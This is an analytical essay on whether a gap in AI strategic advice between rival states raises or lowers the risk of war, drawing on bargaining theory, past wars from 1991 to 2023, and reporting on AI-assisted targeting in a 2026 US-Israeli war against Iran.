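Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to an American promise not to abuse superintelligence. A penalty that seems severe today might not deter a country with overwhelming power, and the leaders who made the promise may change their minds or lose office. They think reassurance becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure that such power is possible, or expect it to be temporary. Those conditions fit an advisor gap fairly well. In the worked example, if B's chance is going to fall to 0.4, A can satisfy B by promising to give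 up about 0.39 more next year than hard bargaining would require. A government might give up that much to protect its reputation or its trade. If B's chance is going to fall to 0.3, A would have to promise 1.39 more, which exceeds a year's prize. The second obstacle remains even when the sacrifice is small, since a new president may not feel bound by an old promise.

### How better advice could become better weapons

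Powell's argument depends on a shift in power that is both large and fast, and a lead in AI advice alone seems more likely to be fast than large. Better plans for existing forces could take effect quickly, because an army can install software in far less time than it takes to build a ship. But the forces themselves limit the gain, and an enemy can adapt once it sees how they are being used. A lead in weapons can be much larger, but it usually takes years to build, which gives a rival time to notice and respond.

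The danger is greatest if the first kind of lead quickly produces the second. An advisor might help a government choose what to build, as the Air Force hopes WarMatrix will. The model behind it might also be good at designing weapons or improving AI, in which case the advisor gap is only the visible part of a wider gap in research. Delaney describes how a country far enough ahead could interfere with its rivals' AI development and build an economic, then industrial, and eventually military advantage. Success is not assured even then, since according to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

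Powell is unsure how often real shifts in power are large enough to cause war. A state that expects to fall behind can often make up part of the difference by spending more on arms, and a worse-advised state could do the same. The strongest statistical evidence for his mechanism comes from American state legislatures, where parties that expect to lose control are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies harder to undo. This suggests that a political faction facing better-advised opponents might try to entrench itself while it still can. It is weaker evidence about armed rivals, because control of an army rarely shifts overnight, as control of a legislature can when a few seats change parties.

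A change of ally is the closest military equivalent. Fearon and David Laitin studied 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139, and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting. Powell takes this as evidence that a third party can move the balance a long way by switching sides. An advisor that showed a government how to win over its rival's main ally might therefore create a more dangerous shift than one that improved its war plans.

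## The case that a gap calms rivals or changes little

On two other views, an advisor gap might do no harm. The first is that a lead in advice can make peace more likely, either because the side that would lose settles or because good advice keeps leaders out of wars they would regret. The second is that advice seldom decides whether states fight, so a gap in its quality changes little.

### When everyone can see who would win

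According to an old argument, war is more likely between equals because both can hope to win. In Fearon's model, an imbalance does not by itself change the risk of war, because the width of the bargaining range depends only on the costs of war. But a lopsided balance leaves less doubt about who would win. William Reed's *Information, Power, and War* (2003) treats rough equality as the condition in which states are least certain of this. Gibilisco and colleagues count Reed's paper among many studies that look for a link between uncertainty and war, and note that some scholars expect uncertainty to make war less likely.

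The outcome of a war should be harder to predict when the two sides look equally strong. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that estimates of relative strength can be wrong by a factor of two either way. If A and B look equal, A may be anything from half as strong as B to twice as strong, so its chance of winning lies between 33 and 67 per cent. If A looks ten times as strong as B, its chance lies in a much narrower range, between 83 and 95 per cent.

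The table shows the risk of war if one side knows the true odds and the other makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In a war, the two sides together lose the equivalent of 0.2 of the prize. All the odds in each range are equally likely.

| Apparent strength of A relative to B | A's possible chance of winning | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33–67% | 40% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 43–75% | 38% |
| 3 to 1 | 60–86% | 22% |
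| 5 to 1 | 71–91% | 0 |

An advisor gap between otherwise equal rivals probably belongs in the second row at best. Software that made an army 1.5 times as effective would be extraordinary, yet here it lowers the risk of war by only 2 points. The gap could easily raise the risk instead. If B cannot tell how much A's advisor adds, so that estimates may be wrong by a factor of 2.5, the risk at 1.5 to 1 is 52 per cent. A gap can calm rivals in this way only if the worse-advised side can see it, and it helps if the better-advised side was already far stronger.

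Even a clear imbalance has often failed to keep the peace. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, lists the wars between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, the United States and Japan in 1941, and the United States and Iraq in 1990 and 2003. In each case the stronger state had at least three times the material capabilities of the weaker one, and in one case 77 times. Russia had about five times Ukraine's capabilities in 2022. These examples leave out the unequal pairs that stayed at peace, so they do not show that imbalance makes war more likely.

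Debs also doubts a common explanation for such wars, that a weak state fights to earn a reputation for toughness because it cannot trust a strong one to stop at its first demand. He calls this link between imbalance and conflict "tenuous". The best-known model, by Todd Sechser, depends on the weak state expecting more future confrontations than the strong one does. In Debs's model, a weak state that fears later demands holds out for more now.

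He thinks imbalance can still cause war, but because of the strong state's ambitions. If the strong state expects a war to eliminate its rival, it would never have to make another concession, so it makes a harsh offer. The weak state may refuse, hoping to survive the first battle and outlast an enemy that tires of fighting. The strong state is then optimistic because it thinks its enemy is weak, and the weak state because it thinks its enemy lacks resolve. This complicates the view that a gap calms rivals, since an advisor that forecast a quick and decisive victory would make the strong state more tempted to make a harsh offer.

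### Advice that restrains its owner

A good advisor can also keep the peace by correcting its own side's overconfidence. In the first bargaining example, A's leaders put their chance of winning at 0.85 when it was 0.6, which ruled out a deal. An advisor that brought their estimate down to 0.79, though still much too high, would make a deal possible. The Russian leaders who felt almost certain of beating Japan in 1904 could have benefited from such a correction.

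But an advisor corrects only the side that owns it. Suppose that A now knows the true odds, and that B puts its own chance of winning at 0.65 instead of 0.4. B will refuse anything below 0.55, which leaves A at most 0.45. A can expect 0.5 from fighting, so the war happens even though A knows the true odds. One good advisor should therefore mean fewer wars of miscalculation than two bad ones, but more than two good ones. Whether a gap looks calming depends partly on whether it replaces two bad advisors or two good ones.

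Private learning can also make peace more likely when a state discovers that it is weak. Gibilisco and colleagues find that greater uncertainty can promote peace in this way, but only when the uncertainty is already large and is mostly about the state's own costs of war. An advisor that estimated casualties or public support might therefore restrain its owner more reliably than one that estimated the odds of winning. American presidents privately tried to gauge the political costs at home before the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but went to war both times.

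Sarah Kreps makes a hopeful version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable work at least as well as people. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), she argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's progress. Once AGI exists, she argues, better prediction could reduce misunderstanding.

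An AI advisor makes a difference only if leaders listen to it. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, recalls that the head of Israel's military intelligence was certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it planned to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. A better simulator would not have helped them, because they would not have used it to simulate that attack.

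In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which they offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and to weigh its recommendations against those of the people in the room, and the assistant became "just another voice". This caution is healthy, but it also gives leaders an easy way to set aside a forecast they dislike.

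Some leaders may believe the warning and still fight. A reader's comment on *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* gives the example of a dictator who starts a war to suppress dissent at home and expects to gain from it even if the country loses.

### The evidence from reconnaissance satellites

Reconnaissance satellites offer some indirect evidence, since they too give one state knowledge that its rival may lack. *Spying from Space* (2021), by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, combined new data on which countries owned such satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. In their summary for the Lowy Institute, they report that countries able to spy from space were significantly less likely to be attacked in a major dispute, even after accounting for material power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries. A would-be attacker that knows it is being watched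 cannot count on surprise, and the satellite's owner has less reason to plan a pre-emptive strike.

However, the states that built satellites were few, technically advanced and often nuclear-armed, and a neighbour would hesitate to attack such a state even if it had no satellites. Statistical controls reduce this problem but probably cannot remove it. The result also concerns attacks on satellite owners, so it does not show that owners themselves became more peaceful. Some historical evidence from the Cold War suggests that they did. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War and allowed the United States a less belligerent stance. But both superpowers had satellites, so this is better evidence that shared knowledge calms rivals than that a gap does.

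Early and Gartzke's explanation depends on satellites being an unusually open kind of spying. Everyone knows they are overhead and it is hard to block their view, so their advantage mostly shows up in diplomacy. A weakness that a traditional spy finds in the enemy's defences is useful only while it stays secret, as was true of the Allies' mobile harbours in 1944. Most of what an AI strategic advisor finds looks more like that kind of secret than like satellite imagery.

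Early warning is the most likely exception, since a state gains by letting its rival know that a surprise attack would fail. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* forecasts that AI prediction will favour defence for 5 to 15 years, partly for this reason. It acknowledges that the public evidence may be skewed, because governments advertise defensive uses and hide offensive ones.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a hard test for the calming view. Writing for Good Authority a few weeks earlier, Early and Gartzke noted that the whole world could see the Russian build-up. They thought Putin might hesitate because an attack without surprise would have to be large. They also warned that satellites show what a state is doing but not why. Putin attacked anyway, though the assault on Kyiv failed. One war cannot disprove a statistical tendency, but in this one the two sides did not settle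 despite visible preparations and an apparently clear imbalance.

### Forecasts do not say what is worth fighting for

The view that a gap changes little rests on the claim that AI supplies prediction but not judgment. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses "prediction" to mean filling in missing information about the present or future, and "judgment" to mean deciding how much each outcome is worth. It argues that AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay had set out this reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020).

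In the bargaining model, leaders' judgment about the costs of war can matter more than an advisor's correction to the odds. An advisor that corrects A's estimate of its chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.60 lowers the smallest share A will accept by 0.05. That share also depends on A's costs of war, which depend on how its leaders weigh dead soldiers and ruined ports against the prize. With a 0.6 chance of winning, a government that puts its costs at 0.1 will accept no less than 0.5, while one that puts them at 0.3 will accept 0.3. That difference is four times the size of the advisor's correction.

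Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how clear the goals are. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can take over much of it. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines have to work together. Strategy and command usually have poor data and disputed goals, so people have the advantage. The choice between war and peace surely belongs with strategy, because major wars are rare and cabinets disagree about what they are for.

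Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, puts more weight on organisation. Commercial AI succeeds where firms have arranged their data and decisions to suit it and get many chances to practise, but war offers few such chances. Two states could install the same system and get very different results because they are organised differently. Lindsay also revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence program in the 1980s. Parnas held that nobody could make such software reliable at its first use, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Military software became dependable through repairs in the field. A government likewise cannot check an AI advisor's forecast of a war without fighting that war.

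### How much a better plan can gain

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects even the first state to use AGI in war to gain only limited advantages. One reason is that competent enemies avoid being predictable. Suppose an attacker must strike in the north or the south, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time where the defender has no reserves but 20 per cent where it has them. If the defender places its reserves by tossing a coin, the attacker succeeds half the time, however good its advisor is. If the defender places them in the north 60 per cent of the time and the advisor notices, an attack in the south succeeds 56 per cent of the time.

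Six points is not much, but it is just enough to make attacking the better choice in the earlier example of a leader with a one-year advantage, if the rival would bargain hard after catching up. So modest gains are reassuring only where war is destructive enough, or where rivals can make lasting promises.

Weisiger adds that the best available plan may still be a gamble. Germany's attack on France in 1940 might have ended with the German forces encircled if the Allies had understood it sooner. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Battlefield success also does not guarantee the desired political result, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expresses confidence that nuclear forces would survive, citing decoys, systems kept off any network and an attacker's inability to test a disarming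 strike in advance.

These arguments should calm leaders only if leaders believe them. Weisiger himself says that military AI will be destabilising if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Some decision-makers are hearing bolder forecasts. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, predicts that AI will reshape the balance of power, partly by changing how well states understand their surroundings.

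### If AI supplies judgment as well

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote when AI's main successes were in tasks such as recognising images, translating text and winning games. Current systems draft and criticise whole war plans, and a president can ask one whether an island is worth a war. Georgia Tech quotes Lindsay himself asking when judgment will be automated and whether some parts of it cannot be. The economic case that prediction and judgment are complements is also less firm than the comparison to bread and butter suggests. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, found that the two reinforce each other only under certain conditions, and that the result changes when better prediction allows machines to make the decisions.

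Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but that governments cannot rely on it for judgment. This seems most defensible for choosing goals, since how much a country should sacrifice for an ally is not a fact that an AI can look up. It seems weaker for deciding how to achieve them. If a cabinet wants to protect trade and avoid heavy casualties, an AI advisor may be better than its ministers at working out which concessions serve those aims. A gap between rivals in this ability would matter even if people still chose the goals and made the decision.

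### Where the views part

Past wars can help test some of these claims. If better information has rarely won wars, a gap gives neither side much reason to attack, although leaders who overrate the gap might attack anyway. If leaders discount unwelcome forecasts, even an excellent advisor will not restrain them.

The calming view and the private-information argument differ mostly over whether both sides can measure a lead. If they can, the lead should bring concessions, but if only the side that holds it can, that side will make demands that its rival takes for a bluff. So it matters whether anyone can judge an advisor's quality before a war, and whether a state would want its rival to know. Even a visible lead calms rivals only while both sides expect it to stay about the same. Tampering could undo the benefits of good advice altogether, because leaders who suspect that a rival has corrupted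 their advisor may ignore a correct warning.

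## Has better information won wars?

In the 1990s the American armed forces adopted doctrines based on the idea that the better-informed side wins. These doctrines had little to do with AI, but the armed forces expected much the same advantage from better information that people now expect from AI advisors. Several wars have since tested the idea.

### What the doctrines promised

In 1996, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2010* based American plans on "information superiority", the ability to keep one's own information flowing while exploiting the enemy's or cutting it off. Satellites, radar aircraft and computers would give commanders a current picture of both sides' forces, so that fewer weapons could destroy more targets. In the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Link (1996) wrote that information superiority could turn an enemy's fog of war "into a wall of ignorance".

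In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka proposed a mechanism they called network-centric warfare. *Managing the Double Edge Sword of Network-Centric Warfare* (Wells 2003) describes it as three overlapping grids: sensors, weapons, and the decision-makers with the computers that connect them. Units that all see the same picture can coordinate without waiting for orders, much as a sale at Wal-Mart automatically reorders the item from its supplier. The network's owner then acts faster than the enemy can respond and, in the best case, leaves it no useful options. Cebrowski also said that the concept could have no definition, because "concepts and definitions are enemies", which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it.

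*Joint Vision 2020*, published in 2000, was more careful. It introduced "decision superiority", which means making better decisions and carrying them out faster than an opponent can react. But it said that information superiority is temporary and does not produce decision superiority without training and suitable organisation. It also dropped an earlier claim that forces would have less need to mass physically, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted.

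Chinese doctrine gives machines a larger role. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligentized" warfare as approaching, and Chinese military writers expect AI to take over part of the commander's thinking. They expect it to find weak points in an enemy's forces and propose strikes faster than a human staff could. The Chinese army has a particular reason to want this, because writers in its own publications complain of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. An AI advisor might help such officers more than it would help experienced ones, but China has not tested the idea in a war.

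The American doctrine drew objections immediately. In *War Isn't A Rational Business* (1998), Hammes argued that an enemy can refuse to fight the kind of war the network is built for. In Mogadishu in 1993, Somali fighters hid among civilians and knew more about American raids than the Americans knew about Somali defences. Fast decisions also help little against an enemy that plans to outlast you. Hammes added that no system under development could "see into the mind of an enemy commander".

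Better information may not even speed up decisions. Wells cites Admiral James Ellis, who commanded American forces in the Kosovo war of 1999. Ellis found that the new technology tempted senior leaders to take over their juniors' decisions, and warned that without discipline it would slow decisions.

### The Gulf War of 1991

The Gulf War seemed to show that better information wins wars. American satellites and radar aircraft followed the Iraqi army, while bombing left Iraq almost unable to track coalition forces. The coalition moved two army corps far to the west without Iraq noticing, then attacked out of the desert. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Some forecasters had expected thousands of American deaths, but fewer than 150 Americans died in combat in the whole war, so the better-informed side had underestimated how well it would do.

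The coalition was less successful at finding what Iraq hid. The US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher. The coalition began the war with two nuclear sites on its target list, but UN inspectors later found more than twenty. American officials also misjudged Saddam Hussein twice. In July 1990 satellites showed his divisions massing near Kuwait, but most officials thought he was bluffing. After the war they expected his generals to overthrow him, but he ruled for another twelve years.

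It is unclear how much of the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War was due to better information. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that American technology was so effective only because badly trained Iraqi troops made mistakes that skilled American crews could exploit. At the battle of 73 Easting, American cavalry ran into Republican Guard positions in a sandstorm and destroyed them, even though the Americans hadn't known exactly where the positions were.

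### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the American military tested its new ideas in a simulated war against a country resembling Iran. More than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. One of the ideas was "operational net assessment", a database for analysing the enemy's politics and economy as well as its forces. It was a kind of forerunner of an AI strategic advisor, though people did the analysis.

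Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, Red, in the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game. He knew that the American side, Blue, could intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had his airfields signal to aircraft with lights. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), explains why he attacked first. Blue had announced a policy of pre-emption and issued demands that expired on 27 July. Van Riper had twice tried and failed to open talks. When a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf that morning, he saw no reason to wait. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), Blue's fleet lost in ten minutes to Red, which launched some of its attacks from commercial ships.

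Red's attack was a pre-emptive war as defined earlier. Red was weaker than Blue, so it had a reason to strike while it still could, and it knew from Blue's ultimatum when to do so.

Blue already had information that could have warned it. According to an assessment from earlier in July, Red was training to hit a valuable American ship with missiles from several directions almost simultaneously. The day before the attack, Red flew a rehearsal with about two thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue did not react. The database described Red's unusual way of communicating, but the people running the exercise assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had bombed its main network. Analysts call this error mirror-imaging, which means expecting an enemy to behave as you would.

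The controllers then restored most of Blue's fleet. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage had counted major warships and four amphibious ships among the losses, but the controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, because Blue needed the rest to continue. On 29 July the exercise director took over Van Riper's command. Controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could bomb them, and scripted the surrender of two islands because Blue did not have enough troops to attack all four. Blue's surveillance never found the general Van Riper was playing, so the controllers scripted his location too.

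Van Riper had criticised the doctrine for years and publicly called the exercise rigged, so he was not a neutral witness. The controllers had practical reasons for what they did, because live troops had to carry out landings on a fixed schedule. Faults in the simulation helped both sides. One fault prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, although correcting it would have saved only one cruiser. Another let Blue fire 117 missile interceptors, 67 more than it could have had in 2007, when the scenario was set.

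The exercise is therefore weak evidence that such an attack would work at sea, and stronger evidence of how an institution can protect a theory it likes. Micah Zenko reports in War on the Rocks that in a similar 2001 exercise, the controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers assumed that future sensors would find the missiles. Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the 2001 exercise had supported its ideas. An AI advisor that learned from such records would conclude that the doctrine works.

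### Iraq from 2003

The invasion of Iraq seven months later went much better for the Americans than the exercise had. They took Baghdad in three weeks. Tracking devices showed commanders where their own units were, but the commanders were less sure about the enemy. At a bridge over the Euphrates near Baghdad, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone heard that one Iraqi brigade was coming. By his account he met three, and his battalion beat them.

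The larger errors concerned the reason for the war and its cost. American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles. Even Hammes, the sceptic, wrote in 1998 as if the weapons existed, listing their location among the things American sensors had failed to discover. The White House budget office expected the war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion, but Congress had provided about $800 billion by 2014. By then nearly 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis had died, most of them after Baghdad fell.

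When a state underestimates the cost of a war, smaller mistakes about other things can rule out a deal. In the first bargaining example, A had to overestimate its chance of winning by 0.2 to rule out a deal. If A also thinks war will cost it only a tenth as much as it will, an overestimate of 0.11 is enough.

Saddam misjudged the war too. He doubted that the Americans would go all the way to Baghdad, and he worried more about a coup or Iran. To deter Iran, he had encouraged some doubt about whether he still had the weapons.

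In January 2003 the US National Intelligence Council warned that Iraq's deep divisions could lead to violence once Saddam had gone, but the warning had little effect on planning. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a January 2005 booklet from the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation with a foreword by Cebrowski, listed Iraq among the places where progress was "most encouraging". An American special operations task force became very good at finding insurgents by pooling its intelligence, and went from about 18 raids a month in 2004 to 300 in 2006. In June 2006 the Americans killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, but the violence went on rising into 2007.

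### Lebanon in 2006 and Gaza in 2023

When Israel went to war with Hezbollah in July 2006, it had excellent information about some targets. In about half an hour on the first night, its aircraft destroyed most of Hezbollah's longer-range rockets, which Israeli intelligence had spent years locating. Israel's leaders expected a short campaign. But Hezbollah also had thousands of smaller rockets that were easier to hide, and it fired about 4,000 in 34 days, including more than 200 on the last full day. It also hit an Israeli warship with a cruise missile. The crew had left the ship's defences off because they did not expect Hezbollah to have such a weapon.

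Hezbollah had predicted Israel's behaviour just as badly. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the capture of two Israeli soldiers if he had known it would lead to such a war. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of Joint Forces Command, told it to stop using "effects-based operations", which it had tested in Millennium Challenge. He cited Israel's experience in Lebanon as one reason.

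Israel's advantage over Hamas in 2023 was even larger. Cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns lined the Gaza border, and Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas attack plan of about 40 pages more than a year earlier. The plan included drones to disable the cameras and guns, and gunmen on paragliders and motorcycles. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst warned that Hamas had held an exercise that closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Senior officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. On 7 October Hamas attacked much as the plan described, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

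Israel knew what Hamas had thought of doing, but misjudged whether Hamas could or would do it. More cameras would not have corrected that.

### Ukraine in 2022

The United States predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine much better than it predicted how the war would go. By late 2021 its intelligence agencies had learned a good deal about Russia's plans, and they warned of a full invasion while Ukraine's own government was still publicly doubtful. But they expected Russia to win quickly. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The Ukrainians held the city, and Russia withdrew from around it within six weeks.

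France made the opposite mistake. Its top general, Thierry Burkhard, said in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia so much that it would choose another option. The French judged the cost correctly but misjudged Vladimir Putin, who seems to have expected little resistance. To predict a rival's decision, an advisor has to work out what the rival believes, including its mistaken beliefs. This could be especially hard for the side with the better advisor, because it may assume that its rival can also see that an attack would fail.

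The United States underestimated Ukraine's will to fight, but six months earlier it had overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive, and Kabul fell within weeks. The error about Ukraine therefore did not simply reflect a habit of underrating allies.

### Finding targets and foreseeing choices

In most of these cases, better information helped a side find and hit targets far more than it helped predict what an enemy or ally would do. AFCEA, an association for military communications, calls air combat one of the best-documented examples of the gains in fighting. Pilots with only voice radio must tell each other what their sensors show, while a data link puts it on everyone's screen. In an Air Force trial in the 1990s, F-15s with a data link shot down about two and a half times as many opponents per loss as F-15s without one.

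The difference arises because a fighter either appears on the radar or does not, and crews learn from each engagement whether they were right. But a leader's decision to fight on may depend on events that have not happened yet, and, as Lindsay pointed out, war offers few chances to practise. Enemies also adapt, and Clark argues in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* that American adversaries deliberately avoid the kinds of situation American forces have prepared for. Before Ukraine's counteroffensive of 2023, American, British and Ukrainian officers played eight tabletop war games, and in the best case Ukrainian troops would reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. Russian minefields, helicopters and drones stopped them far short of the sea.

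But the pattern has exceptions. American intelligence foresaw Putin's decision to invade, and the National Intelligence Council foresaw much of the trouble in Iraq. The cases are also a biased sample, because people remember surprises and failures better than warnings that worked. Israel fought Hezbollah again in 2024, after penetrating its supply chain and leadership. Israel blew up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and killed Nasrallah, and in November Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire without the truce in Gaza that it had long demanded. Wartime codebreaking has had other successes.

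The sample also has a deeper bias, because a weaker state that sees no way around its rival's advantage may concede without fighting, which leaves no war to study. An unusually large share of the wars that do happen will then be ones in which the weaker side thought it had found a way around that advantage. So these cases probably understate how much information helps in general. They are a better guide for a leader about to attack a rival that has refused to give in.

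Better targeting changes p, the chance of winning, while better foresight improves a government's estimate of p and of its costs of fighting. If a better AI advisor mainly improved one side's targeting, that side would be stronger but no better at judging when to fight. It would have more reason to attack while its advantage lasted, and would be no less likely to start a war it regretted.

### Whether an AI advisor would be different

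A defender of AI advisors could reply that most of these were advantages in sensors and data, whereas a strong AI strategic advisor might reason about what people missed. Unlike the 2026 war against Iran, these wars all came before the current generation of AI systems, so they cannot rule this out. In several of them, the crucial facts were already on file. Blue had noted Red's training, Israel had Hamas's plan, and Washington had its warning about Iraq. An AI that read everything and had no career to protect might have taken these facts more seriously than busy officers did. It could also play the enemy thousands of times and look for the kind of attack that Van Riper found.

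Better information seems more likely to help with some failures than with others. Nobody could have known for certain from any files that Ukraine's president would stay in Kyiv, or how his soldiers would respond. And leaders who ignored a good forecast might have ignored a better one too.

False alarms are another difficulty, because intelligence files contain many plans that nobody carries out. Suppose that one threatening plan in a hundred leads to an attack. If an advisor raises the alarm over 90 per cent of the plans that lead to attacks and 10 per cent of those that don't, only about 8 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If it raises the alarm over only 1 per cent of the plans that don't lead to attacks, that figure rises to about 48 per cent, so better reasoning about intentions could be very valuable even without new data. Leaders may stop listening after repeated false alarms.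 Israel raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come, then hesitated before the real attack that October.

Even a warning that puts the chance of attack at 8 per cent can be useful to a defender that can take precautions that require little. Israel could have moved a few more battalions to the Gaza border without being sure that Hamas would attack. A government that plans to start a war needs much more certainty from its advisor, because its success depends on how the enemy's soldiers and population react, and an attack is hard to reverse.

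## The 2026 war against Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the closest thing so far to a war between enemies with very unequal AI. American forces chose targets with help from one of the world's leading AI models. Nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield, according to Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks security threats, although Russia may have given it drone tactics refined with AI in Ukraine. Nine months later, the United States and Israel had not won, despite having better AI. There is hardly any evidence that AI gave American leaders strategic advice, although some critics blame bad advice from AI for the result.

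### What the AI did

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. It required the armed forces to adopt the most advanced new models within 30 days of their release and set up a board that could waive internal rules on testing, contracting and hiring, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The strategy was only weeks old when the war began, and the main targeting system was much older, so the strategy probably explains little of what followed.

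Project Maven started in 2017 as an effort to search drone footage automatically. Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of it in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask the combined system for a list of missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. It suggests which unit should attack and with which weapon, then reviews the damage reports and draws up a new list within minutes. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that Maven's tools can create and test courses of action. Planning is one of an AI strategic advisor's jobs, but Klare describes Maven planning individual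 strikes.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets by the 38th day. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. One also hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare writes that the assessment also found the building was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error for the strike.

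Khamenei's son succeeded him, and within days Iran had almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June as a step towards ending the war. In July the fighting flared up again and President Donald Trump declared the ceasefire over, as Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*. American forces then bombed the area around the strait for two weeks.

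Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was running out of targets only for the strikes around the Strait of Hormuz. His forces had still not hit 20 per cent of the targets chosen for the main campaign, or roughly 3,000 if the 13,000 were the other 80 per cent. Cooper saw no point in continuing the smaller campaign, and Trump paused it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, describes the shortage more broadly than this original report, writing that by July the military had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran. By early August a senior officer at Central Command was asking intelligence staff for "creative" ideas, according to a CNN report relayed by Shaffer (2026), in *CENTCOM seeks 'creative' ways to pressure Iran as Trump's options narrow*.

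On 23 November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks and continuing strikes by both sides. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait.

### What Trump heard before the war

*Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), by New York Times reporters in The Irish Times, gives the fullest account of the decision. On 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to the White House to argue for a joint attack, with the head of the Mossad intelligence agency on a screen behind him. The Israelis said that bombing could destroy Iran's missile program in a few weeks and would leave the government too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz. They also expected street protests to resume and, with Mossad's help, possibly bring down the government.

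American analysts worked overnight to check these claims. They concluded that the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that the claims about an uprising and a new secular government were "detached from reality". John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told Trump that the scenarios for regime change were "farcical", though he added that wars are unpredictable and regime change could happen. Trump replied that it would be "their problem". It was unclear whether he meant the Israelis or the Iranian people.

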